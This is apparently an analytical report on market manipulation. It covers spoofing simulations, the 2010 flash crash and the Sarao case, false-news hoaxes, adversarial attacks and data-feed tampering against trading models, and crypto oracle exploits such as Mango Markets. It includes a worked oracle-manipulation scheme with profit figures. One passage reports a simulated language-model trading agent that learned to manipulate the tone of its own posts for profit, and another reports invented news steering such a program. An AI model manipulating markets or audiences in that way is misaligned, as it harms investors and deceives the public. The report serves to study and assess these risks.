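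The average price rise was tens of units on a share worth about 100,000, or a few hundredths of 1%. We can infer little about real markets from these arbitrary units, but a change this small is not a crash even within the model.

In a second experiment, the spoofer bought one share cheaply, kept up the fake order for 1,000 steps and then sold. A trader who did the same without the fake order served as the comparison.

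| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of orders on each side of the book | 12 | 30 |
| Change in combined gains of order-book users | −184 | −238 |
| Change in combined gains of the other traders | +19 | +40 |
| Profit from buying cheaply and selling later | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Profit from doing the same with a fake order | 206.1 | 50.5 |

The fake order added only about 4 units of profit in either market, an increase of 2% in the smaller market and 9% in the larger one, where profits without the fake order were lower. The ordinary traders' net loss was under 1% of the most they could have earned by trading.

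The researchers then let the ordinary traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present. Fewer of them used the order book, but in most settings some still did, because the information was worth more to them than their losses to the spoofer. This is evidence against the idea that markets will learn to ignore spoofers.

Exchanges could instead show traders less of the order book. Wang, Hoang and colleagues tested a market that hides the best few prices on each side, which forces the spoofer to place fake orders further from the best prices. This greatly reduced the price distortion and the spoofer's profit. But hiding four price levels made the order book much less useful to honest traders, so exchanges would have to hide fewer. A spoofer could send small test orders to uncover the hidden prices, but the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

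### Thin and deep markets

The simulation made spoofing easy, because the fake order was about 17 times the average number of orders on one side of the book in the smaller market and nearly 7 times in the larger one. Another simulation, *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020), found that a spoofer can profit when its fake orders outnumber the genuine orders waiting in the book. Outnumbering them may take very little money in a share with a dozen waiting orders, but a great deal in a major index future.

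In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues added a market maker and varied liquidity by changing how tightly its orders clustered around the share's estimated value. Their spoofer could no longer react instantly, so other traders sometimes filled its fake orders and left it with unwanted shares. It still profited in all nine settings, but much less in liquid markets. After tuning, its best selling price was 140 price steps above the estimated value in the least liquid market and only 10 above it in the most liquid.

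The market maker weakened the spoofer by placing sell orders near the estimated value. These orders raised S in the formula above, so low bids looked more promising again. Buyers also took these cheaper offers before the spoofer's own sell order. Speed helped the spoofer, particularly in liquid markets. A spoofer that returned about every 50 steps instead of every 167 earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market and 12.6% more in the least liquid.

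Records from real exchanges agree only in part. Wang and Wellman cite a study by Lee and colleagues, which used data identifying individual accounts on the Korea Exchange and found that spoofers preferred volatile shares in small companies with opaque management. But Wang (2015), a study of Taiwanese index futures, found that spoofing was more likely when trading was busy. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Wang's study also found spoofing profitable and destabilising. Deep markets therefore do not keep spoofers out, although they seem to make each fake order less effective.

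### Steering without a profit motive

Both the Timber Hill traders and the spoofer in these simulations traded for profit. That motive limits the damage, because a manipulator who has pushed a price up must sell to collect the profit, and selling pushes the price back down.

Someone who only wanted to distort the price could skip both that step and the large first purchase. In the invented Timber Hill example, six purchases of 10 shares would raise both of the robot's prices by NOK 3, or about 3%. If the shares later sold for the original NOK 99, the total cost would be NOK 135 plus fees.

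However, those six purchases would move only one robot's prices in one little-traded share. The Timber Hill method cost little partly because it targeted a single program and gave other traders little reason to react. The majority thought it fairly harmless for the same reasons. To start a cascade, an attacker would have to get many programs to react at once, most likely in a large market where other traders and market makers would trade against the attacker. US authorities accused the trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the 2010 flash crash in this way, but his role is disputed.

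Gu and colleagues' results fit the conditional view best. Their spoofer always used a fake order of the same size, but it did more harm when the market maker's orders were sparse and far from the share's value. Real market makers may pull back similarly when they become nervous, so a deep market could become easier to steer just when a fall in prices would do the most damage. However, the simulations do not include a crisis, and the market maker in them never stops trading.

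## Whether a manipulator caused the 2010 flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a leading US share index, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The 2015 US spoofing case against Navinder Sarao, a London trader, is the closest thing to a test of whether one manipulator can start a cascade in a large market, but the main academic studies explain the crash in other ways.

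### The afternoon of 6 May

The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by staff at two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. Times here are New York time, one hour ahead of Chicago, where the E-mini S&P 500 future trades.

Prices had been falling since the morning. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) called the markets "skittish all day", largely because of worsening economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers had trouble finding buyers.

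At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If other traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next was 1,800. The same contracts changing hands repeatedly raised the target as much as purchases by new buyers did.

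At first, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price gaps between markets) absorbed the sales. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and other intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell. High-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect. This raised trading volume, and the selling program responded to volume.

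By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that day's prices, roughly $60 million of further sales would have filled every remaining buy order.

The fall reached shares within minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Falling share prices then triggered stop-loss orders from small investors. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent.

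At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, because the next stop orders would have pushed the price too far. The futures stabilised and soon began to rise, but some shares kept falling. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, Procter & Gamble hit its low at 2:47:15. The New York Stock Exchange had halted normal trading in the share, but orders then went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier price.

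### Sarao's orders

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how Sarao had a commercial trading platform modified in 2009. His layering program placed four to six very large sell orders, one price step apart, starting at least three or four steps from the best offer. The program moved all of them whenever the market moved, so they rarely traded but stayed within the ten price levels that other traders can see. On twelve days that the CFTC examined closely, they averaged 504 contracts each, compared with 7 for other traders' orders.

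On those days Sarao usually ran the program for less than six minutes at a time. The CFTC alleged that the price dropped while his orders were in the order book and typically rebounded once he cancelled them, and that he traded to profit from both moves. He made about $6.4 million over the twelve days.

On 6 May Sarao ran it for much longer, from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. without a break. The orders totalled 3,000 contracts (about $170 million) at first and 3,600 (just over $200 million) from about 2:13. They made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book, and by 2:40 they were almost as large as all the buy orders combined. He also placed 135 sell orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45, totalling 32,046 contracts, and cancelled all but three before any part had traded. On the days the CFTC studied, he typically cancelled such orders within two seconds.

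The authorities published two different counts of how often the program changed its orders. The complaint gives more than 19,000 changes, while the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), which summarises the final court order, gives more than 81,000. The lower figure covers only the long run from 12:17 to 2:40, and the higher one covers the whole day. The different periods could explain the gap, but the program would then have made about 500 changes a minute in the other two hours or so, compared with about 130 during the long run, so the two documents may also count changes differently. Neither figure is a good measure of pressure on the price, because the program changed its orders when the market moved, and a volatile market would have produced a high count even if nobody had reacted to those orders.

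The timing matters more:

| New York time | Sarao | E-mini market |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20–10:26 a.m. | Runs the program for six minutes with 2,100 contracts | Price falls 0.39% |
| 12:17 p.m. | Starts the long run | Prices drift down |
| 2:32 | Program still on | Waddell & Reed starts selling |
| 2:40 | Switches the program off | Sell orders far outnumber buy orders |
| 2:41–2:44 | Still in the period of manual orders | Price falls 3% |
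| 2:45 | Period of manual orders ends | Price falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds, then trading pauses |

The steepest fall therefore came after Sarao had cancelled his largest orders at 2:40. If those orders had been holding the price down, it should have recovered once they were gone, as the CFTC says it typically did on other days. Sarao could still have contributed if the orders had already scared buyers away, or if his 135 manual orders kept pushing the price down. The CFTC does not say how many of the manual orders came after 2:40.

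### Competing explanations

The CFTC (2015) alleged when it announced the charges that Sarao had helped create an extreme imbalance in the order book, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Terry Hendershott, an expert for the government, had found that large imbalances at price levels far from the best offer significantly affected later prices.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined a millisecond-accurate record of all ten visible price levels on each side of the order book. They found an unusual excess of sell orders before the crash, but only at the deeper levels, while the first four looked fairly balanced. This pattern matches the way Sarao's program worked. However, several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances and no crash.

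They then estimated how much such an imbalance moves the price, using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 and the equation

r(t) = β₀ + β₁ d(t−1) + ε(t)

where r is the percentage price change over five seconds, d is the number of contracts for sale minus the number that others want to buy during the previous five seconds, and ε is the part that the equation leaves unexplained. For levels four to seven, an extra 2,400 contracts for sale lowered the next five-second return by 0.0135 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of 1%, and the E-mini lost about 500 of them in the crash. Without 6 May in the sample, the estimate dropped to 0.0084 and was no longer statistically significant.

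Comparing 0.0135 basis points with 500 is slightly unfair, because Sarao's orders were in the book for much longer than five seconds. The long run contained 1,716 five-second intervals. If 3,600 contracts had the estimated effect in every interval, the total would be about 35 basis points, or 0.35%, spread over more than two hours. That might be a worthwhile profit for a trader who buys and sells thousands of contracts, but it is small next to a 5% fall.

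A better objection is that the equation estimates an average effect over mostly ordinary days. Fake orders might have almost no effect on 33 days but a large one on the day when buyers were already leaving the market. That would explain why the estimate is larger with 6 May included. Aldrich and colleagues think it is larger because Sarao happened to be active while something else pushed prices down. Both explanations fit the data, and one crash is not enough evidence to choose between them.

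The researchers' own explanation follows the regulators' report, which attributed the crash to a large automated sale in an unsettled market. They illustrated it with a simulation in which two high-frequency traders shared a market with an agent representing all other traders. When the price had fallen two steps over two periods, a high-frequency trader sold to all the best buy orders and then quoted lower prices. The researchers ran 100 simulations of about 17 minutes for each setting and counted a crash whenever the price moved more than 5% within roughly a minute.

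| Chance that the agent for everyone else acts in each period | Runs with a crash, balanced trading | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

Extra selling made crashes more common, but a lack of ordinary traders had a larger effect. The percentages are not forecasts, since real markets do not crash in half of all 17-minute periods. The simulation contains no spoofer, so it supports the claim that a crash could happen without Sarao but cannot measure how much he contributed.

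Aldrich and colleagues also found that, from 2:42:45, some SPY trades made outside the exchanges appeared in the published price data up to 90 seconds late, so old and new prices alternated in the same feed. Trading programs that couldn't tell which prices were current might have withdrawn their orders. In the researchers' data, the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after the futures pause and recovered only when the late prices stopped, so the pause may have done less to end the fall than is usually thought. They call this explanation preliminary, because the delays could equally have resulted from the rush to trade.

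Kirilenko and colleagues studied confidential records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They used the first three days to identify intermediaries. The most active of these, the high-frequency traders, followed the same pattern during the crash as before it, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. In a May 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Kirilenko's slides, also titled *The Flash Crash*, attribute the crash to a brief shortage of longer-term buyers, during which other traders would take the contracts only at a very large discount.

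This study cannot rule out that Sarao helped cause the crash, because it uses records of completed trades and he cancelled nearly all his fake orders before they traded. If those orders had persuaded other people to sell, the data would show the sales but not the reason for them.

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) attributes the crash to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets, but calls its evidence suggestive. Normally, when the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which brings in buyers from outside Chicago. Once they stop, a large seller has to rely on buyers in Chicago. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen had order-book data at 25-millisecond intervals and Waddell & Reed's own trading records. INSEAD's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, summarised a related finding that the shares whose prices first diverged between venues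 also crashed first.

Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. By then the E-mini had lost most or all of the first 3%. A breakdown at that moment could explain why the price then fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, but it cannot have started the decline.

### From "contributed" to "caused"

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a civil court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also admitted the CFTC's allegations, including that he had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. The court order cites the regulators' preliminary findings that the imbalance contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, which, "in conjunction with other market events", contributed directly to the crash. Each step leaves room for other causes, and if the contribution at every step was small, Sarao's overall contribution to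 the crash would be very small.

Sarao's admission is good evidence of what he did and intended, but much weaker evidence of what caused the crash, because he could not know why thousands of other traders and programs sold or withdrew.

Navinder Sarao's orders were clearly not enough to cause a crash by themselves. He ran his layering program on at least 442 days, and the flash crash happened on only one of them, 6 May 2010. On 4 May he switched the program on 31 times, traded 130,030 contracts and made $876,823, without any comparable crash. It is harder to say whether the crash would have happened without him. Aldrich and colleagues think it probably would have, since a stressed market and the Waddell & Reed sale are enough to explain it. But they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to the imbalance deep in the order book, or that any one of millions of other actions that day tipped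 the market.

Waddell & Reed's sales are a more convincing cause than Sarao's orders. The sales were real, all went in one direction, and continued through the steepest fall. Sarao also traded about 62,000 contracts, but the CFTC describes a strategy of repeatedly buying and selling to end the day with no position. He may have weakened the market slightly before the sale began, but the available evidence does not support the claim that he caused the crash.

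### What the case means for the three views

The crash is still relevant to the cascade view even though no manipulator caused it, because a fall in one futures contract spread to hundreds of shares before most people could react. Mother Jones (2010) found the official explanation hardly reassuring, since regulators can, at least in theory, police manipulation, but a lawful $4 billion sale had been enough to crash a jittery market. A hostile trader who did not need a profit could sell in the same way, though Menkveld and Yueshen found that such a crash can be extremely costly for the seller.

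Even so, prices recovered the same afternoon, as the containment view predicts, but not because anyone discovered an attack and stopped it. Sarao was still using the layering program in 2014, so the part of the containment argument about discovering and stopping attacks fails here.

If the effect of Sarao's program depended on how stressed the market was, that would explain why it did little on most days and might have mattered on 6 May. But a program that never mattered would leave the same record of at least 441 days without a crash and one day with one. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare how other traders reacted to his orders on several stressed days and on calm ones.

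The first investigation did not identify Sarao. Mother Jones quoted a New York Times article saying that the 2010 report had found no market manipulation behind the plunge. It is unclear whether investigators had looked for spoofing, but their early approach was unlikely to reveal it. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that they were concentrating on the hour from 2 to 3 p.m. and on the ten largest position holders on each side. Sarao had started his long run of spoofing well before 2 p.m., and he normally held no position at the end of the day. A search by trading volume would have been more likely to find him, since he had been the fifth-largest E-mini trader two days earlier. He was charged almost five years after the crash, so the lack of a known manipulator behind other crashes is only weak evidence that there was none.

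## How false news and altered data mislead trading systems

A false tweet caused a brief fall in US share prices on 23 April 2013. Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that two explosions in the White House had injured President Obama. The main US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes, according to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*. Reuters estimated that this erased $136.5 billion from the S&P 500's value. The AP and the White House denied the report, prices recovered just as quickly, and most indexes ended the day higher.

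The $136.5 billion figure is the price fall multiplied by all the shares in existence, including those whose owners didn't sell. A 1% fall of that size implies that the companies were worth about $13.7 trillion. Only people who sold during the dip actually lost money.

A hacker group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, though its motive was unclear. Shane Shook, a security executive, told KQED that algorithms started the selling after picking up alarming words. This is plausible, but he offered no measurements, and people could also have read the twelve-word message and sold within two minutes.

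### Fast and slow firms on the Toronto exchange

In *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, Baldauf and Mollner (2016) used the hoax as a natural experiment, because nobody in the market could foresee it and its timing is known to the second. The false post appeared at 1:07:50 p.m., and an AP reporter confirmed the hack 132 seconds later. They studied the Toronto Stock Exchange, where a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 0.95% in just over two minutes.

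When bad news arrives, a market maker's standing offer to buy becomes stale because its price is now higher than the share seems to be worth. Other traders rush to sell at that price while the market maker tries to cancel the offer first. Baldauf and Mollner ranked 90 trading organisations by speed, which they estimated from how much each had traded that morning at newly established prices. They compared the half-minute around the post with the next 110 seconds.

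During the half-minute, a typical fast organisation's standing orders filled about 1,155 fewer shares per second than a slow one's, after adjusting for how much each had traded that morning. Afterwards, they filled about 4,600 more per second. Firms made less than usual on their filled standing orders during the half-minute and more than usual afterwards. The fast organisations therefore avoided more of the less profitable trades and got more of the profitable ones, while the slow ones still had outdated quotes in the market.

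A fast organisation gained only an extra C$0.79 per second, or about C$110 over the whole 140 seconds. Baldauf and Mollner valued everyone's trades just before the denial, so their figures leave out any later recovery. A slow firm that had bought at the old price and kept the shares probably recovered much of its loss within minutes.

The exchange's data identify many of the organisations behind trades but not those behind cancelled quotes, so Baldauf and Mollner infer cancellations from the missing trades. Fast organisations also traded less in shares whose price did not change. Baldauf and Mollner suggest that these organisations' programs cancelled quotes as a precaution, before anyone could tell which shares the news would affect. If so, a false report can briefly reduce opportunities to trade even in the shares of unrelated companies.

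Only two of the 90 organisations were in the fastest group, yet they accounted for 38% of the trades filled by standing orders that morning. Each may have represented several clients, but the market still relied on two organisations for a lot of its liquidity. The study detected no difference in behaviour between official market makers, which have agreed to keep quoting, and others of the same speed.

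### Why cancelled quotes can make a price fall

A price can fall sharply even if hardly anyone sells. The hypothetical order book below shows how many shares traders offer to buy at each price, before and after the fastest firms cancel their orders.

| Price offered | Shares wanted before | Shares wanted after |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 4,000 | 0 |
| $99.90 | 5,000 | 0 |
| $99.50 | 3,000 | 100 |
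| $99.00 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The best available price drops from $100.00 to $99.50 before anyone has sold a share. Suppose a saver who has not seen the news then sells 300 shares at whatever price is available. Before the cancellations, all 300 would have sold at $100. Now 100 sell at $99.50 and 200 at $99, so a sale of less than $30,000 has lowered the latest price by 1%. Someone would have had to sell about $1.2 million of shares to get the price that low before the cancellations.

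Programs that follow the latest price may then respond to a 1% fall by selling too, and stop-loss orders may add to the selling. Prices can recover just as quickly, because firms only need to put their old quotes back.

This mechanism probably accounts for only part of the AP fall, since traders also sold against stale quotes. In the Toronto fund, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was usually at its one-cent minimum before the hoax and only occasionally wider afterwards, so market makers must have replaced their old quotes with lower ones almost immediately. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, buy orders in the E-mini nearly ran out. The AP hoax shows that false news can make firms reprice, but it is weak evidence that false news could make them stop trading.

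### The false tariff headline of April 2025

A much larger swing followed a false headline on 7 April 2025, when investors were already nervous about President Trump's new tariffs. NPR traced the headline to a Fox News interview at about 8:30 a.m. The interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett said only that the president would decide. Posts on the social network X then claimed that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

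The earliest post NPR found came from an account called Hammer Capital, with about 1,100 followers, at around 10:11. A minute later traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. An account called Walter Bloomberg, which has over 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, then repeated the claim. The television channel CNBC showed it in a banner, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. Both later withdrew the claim.

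Dow Jones Market Data put the swings in US share values between 10:08 and 10:18 at $2.4 trillion. This period began three minutes before the Hammer Capital post, so either the rumour was already circulating elsewhere or something else caused part of the movement. The person behind the account said the information came from "trading desks" but would not elaborate.

It is also unclear exactly when prices reversed. *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose over 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain, and that the White House denial came an hour after the Walter Bloomberg post. But the ten-minute window suggests that prices may have started falling before the denial, perhaps when people on X began asking for a source.

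Neither account shows a deliberate attack, and the headline may have come from a careless reading of the interview. People clearly reacted to it, and algorithms almost certainly did too, because they handle so much of US trading. Neither NPR nor Roberts estimates the algorithms' share of the reaction.

The index moved about seven times as far as it had in 2013, which seems to support the conditional view. But a tariff pause would have directly raised many companies' expected profits, so the same headline might also have caused a large jump in a calm market. The case is also worrying because nobody had to hack a news agency. However, false posts that move no prices rarely make the news, so these two successes are weak evidence of how often such an attack would work.

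Both false reports were easy to check. A reporter in the White House basement was among those who corrected the AP post. A false claim about a bank's hidden losses might last longer, because outsiders could not disprove it within minutes.

### Small changes computed to mislead a model

Hoaxes mislead people as well as programs, but researchers have also looked for inputs that mislead only programs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to make the model err. Suppose a model multiplies each of 6,000 numbers by either 1 or −1, adds up the results and predicts a price rise if the total is positive. Random changes of 0.01 to each number mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.8. An attacker who knows the multipliers can choose whether to add or subtract 0.01 from each number so that every change pushes the total in the same direction, which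 moves it by 60.

Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker who knows the network can calculate how a small change in each input would affect its error. A standard method then uses

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where x is the original input, ε is the largest change allowed, L is the model's error and ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to each input. The formula raises every input that would increase the error and lowers every input that would reduce it.

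*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to order books. Its models used 6,000 snapshots covering one minute to predict whether a price measure would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The measure was an average of the ten best buying and selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. An attacker could therefore change it by placing orders, even if none of them traded.

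In the first test, the attacker knew the model, the correct answer and everything that would happen during the minute. The table shows how often the models were right. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Share and model | No attack | Random orders | Computed orders | Money needed for the computed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear model | 35% | 34% | 17% | $26,808 |
| Ford, simple neural network | 37% | 33% | 7% | $24,055 |
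| Ford, recurrent neural network | 36% | 37% | 22% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear model | 34% | 37% | 29% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, simple neural network | 36% | 34% | 28% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, recurrent neural network | 37% | 36% | 36% | $5,327 |

The random orders had little effect, even with a budget of over $2 million. The last column shows the average amount needed to pay for all the computed orders if they traded. Few of them traded, so the attacker lost less than $1 on average before fees. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded, so adding even one share changed the average by a relatively large amount.

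Goldblum and colleagues say that an attack that relies on future data and a rival's private model poses no real security threat, because no attacker has either. They then computed one fixed sequence of orders from past data and tested it on new data, both against the model used to compute it and against others. For Ford stock, orders equal to about 1% of the shares in the order book changed between 9.5% and 40.5% of the correct predictions they targeted, with the highest rate against a model the attacker had not seen. But only about 36% of predictions were correct before the attack, so even at the highest rate it turned fewer than 15% of all predictions from right to wrong.

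### Altering the data feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who controls the price data that a broker sends to trading programs. The attacker could be a hacker who intercepts one program's feed, a dishonest broker, or someone who has broken into the broker's systems.

Researchers attacked three neural networks that read 25 minutes of share prices and predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. The networks were right about two-thirds of the time. For each network and share, the researchers prepared a single pattern of price changes averaging about 0.02%, or less than 4 cents on a $141 share. With these changes, the networks predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

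Many of the predictions counted in the 92% would have occurred without the attack, because half of the test cases were real price rises and a network with balanced errors would have predicted a rise about half the time. The attack still changed many predictions, and patterns computed for one network worked 93–95% of the time on the others. Nehemya and colleagues think the patterns transferred because the same code prepared the data for all of the networks, so this result is only weak evidence that the attack would work on a firm's private model.

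The attack worked least well in the week of 2–8 February 2018, when share prices dropped sharply. This may not contradict the conditional view, because the researchers only tried to make the networks predict rises, which is presumably harder when prices are falling. They did not test whether false signs of a further fall would work better in such a week, which is the case that matters most for a crash.

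None of the automatic defences tested worked well. One detector missed the altered data, and another raised many false alarms. Training the networks on altered examples made them harder to mislead but lowered their accuracy from almost 70% to a little under 60%. Comparing prices from several brokers would be simpler, although it costs money and small timing differences could cause false alarms. A blockchain program that relies on a single oracle can't make this comparison because it receives only one price.

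### What later studies found

Later researchers attacked models that read text. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), Xie, Wang and colleagues let the attacker add one tweet, a copy of a real one with a single word changed. In one example, the real tweet said that the mining company BHP expected details of a company split "to be filled in" on Tuesday. Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" switched the model's prediction from a rise to a fall, although the new wording makes no sense to a person.

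Such tweets reversed 12–20% of the correct predictions in three models, compared with 5–12% for random changes. In a two-year trading simulation, they increased the loss of an investor who started with $10,000 by $3,200. The investor apparently lost about a quarter of the money even without the attack, so a competent firm would not have kept using this strategy. The attacker also needed to know how the model worked, and Xie and colleagues left attacks on unknown models to future research.

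*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project, attacked a newer model that forecasts share prices 20 days ahead. Changing daily prices by up to 2% doubled the slope of the predicted trend, and a detector could barely distinguish the altered prices from real ones. But a 2% error in a published closing price should be easy to find by checking another source. The paper also describes malware that could alter the data inside the victim's computer. An attacker with that much access might find it easier to change the firm's orders directly.

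Newer attacks target trading programs that use language models. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) used invented news to change one such program's decisions in 62% of simulated tests. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) simulated a trading program that learned to increase its profit by manipulating the tone of its own social media posts.

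### Whether the attacks would work in a live market

Goldblum and colleagues added their orders to a recording of past trading, in which nobody else could react. In a live market, other programs would respond to the orders and change the data that the target reads. This might weaken or strengthen the attack, but a test on a recording cannot show which.

Their fixed sequence also starts at the beginning of the minute that the model reads. A real program may make a new prediction every second, each using a slightly different minute of data, and the study did not test whether the sequence still works when it and the minute start at different times. Nehemya and colleagues also object that the order book for heavily traded shares may change completely before the attacker has finished. This is a serious problem for orders computed on the spot, but less so for a sequence prepared in advance.

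An attacker who controls a broker's feed avoids some of these difficulties but can mislead only the customers who use that feed. If their programs start buying too much, traders with correct data can sell to them at a profit, which should limit the price rise unless the misled programs make up a large part of the market.

Neither study tested what happens after the wrong prediction. A trading firm may ignore a weak signal, limit the size of each trade or combine the model with other information. Nehemya and colleagues warn that several misled programs could start a cascade and affect the whole market, especially if many inexperienced traders use the same free software. They did not simulate any trades, so the cascade remains a guess. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a May 2026 survey, still lists robustness in changing, real-time financial systems as an open question.

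For now, false news is a more plausible way to move a whole market than altered data. It has done so at least twice, it reaches many firms at once, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the firms' models.

### The hedge fund attack that BAE Systems withdrew

In June 2014, CNBC reported what looked like a real case of hackers sabotaging a trading system. Themis Trading's *Can CIA Agent Jack Ryan Stop The Next Rogue Stock Market Algorithm?* (2014) quotes the story. Criminals had supposedly installed malware at a large hedge fund in late 2013, delayed its orders by up to a few thousandths of a second and copied its trade details. The source was BAE Systems Applied Intelligence, a security company that said it had investigated the attack.

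On 2 July BAE Systems withdrew the story, admitting in its *Correction* (2014) that it had presented an illustrative scenario as a real client case. CNBC had warned readers that it could not verify the details, but according to Poynter (2014), the warning came about 800 words into the article and was missing from the television report. By 2 July, as The Register (2014) noted, the story had received worldwide coverage, and the Center for Financial Stability had announced a partnership to protect financial firms from such attacks.

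BAE Systems still called the scenario plausible. The Toronto results suggest why, since a firm whose cancellations arrive late gets stuck with bad trades. But the story is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack. Any real cases could stay secret, because a hedge fund has good reason not to tell its investors that someone has tampered with its trading.

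## Price-feed attacks and forced liquidations in crypto markets

In crypto lending, a false price can directly release depositors' money. A lending program on a blockchain lends depositors' coins to anyone who posts enough collateral. No one checks who the borrower is or whether the collateral's price makes sense. The program takes the price from its oracle, so an attacker who controls the oracle for a few minutes can determine how much the program will lend.

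### How a program values collateral

Lending programs differ in their details, but a common test is the health factor,

H = (q × p × t) / D

where q is the number of coins posted as collateral, p is the oracle's price for one coin, t is the liquidation threshold and D is the debt. Suppose a borrower posts 10 coins priced at $100 and borrows $700, and the threshold is 80%. H is then 800/700, or 1.14. If the price falls below $87.50, H drops below 1, and the program lets anyone repay the debt in return for collateral at a discount. Bots compete for that discount, so liquidation tends to follow quickly. A second limit, the maximum loan-to-value ratio, caps the original loan. At 75%, this borrower could have taken up to $750.

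The program can count the coins and the debt itself, but it has to get p from outside.

### Borrowing instead of selling

Suppose an attacker owns a million tokens that trade at one cent each, worth $10,000 in total. Few are for sale, so the attacker can push the price to $1 by spending $50,000 on more of them on a small exchange. The lending program's oracle takes its price from that exchange, so the program now values the original million tokens at $1 million and lends $750,000 in dollar-backed coins against them. The attacker keeps the loan and the token falls back to a cent. The collateral is worth $10,000 again, so the depositors have lost $740,000. The attacker's profit is about $690,000.

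The lending program accepts the attacker's whole stake as collateral at the latest price, so the attacker, unlike a manipulator on a stock exchange, doesn't need to find a buyer at the inflated price.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used this method against Mango Markets, a blockchain program for trading and lending. He traded with himself to push up the price of its token, MNGO, then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to withdraw about $110 million. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that he called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". Godfrey's *Mango Markets Hacker Avraham Eisenberg's Fraud Charges Dismissed* reports that Eisenberg later returned over $67 million, which would leave up to $43 million unreturned.

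A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, in what the U.S. Department of Justice called its first case of open-market manipulation in crypto. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions, apparently because the conduct had too little connection with New York, and acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors would have to decide whether to bring the vacated charges again.

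The wire fraud charge required a false statement, and Subramanian found none. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that pressing "borrow" meant promising to repay. He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because the platform had measured its value automatically.

Prosecutors appealed, and in a filing of 22 December 2025 they cited instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their health ratio above zero. They also compared Mango's algorithm with the software that banks use to approve loans. But bank borrowers normally sign a contract to repay, and the lack of such a promise was central to the acquittal, so the ruling would probably be of little use to someone who deceives a bank's software.

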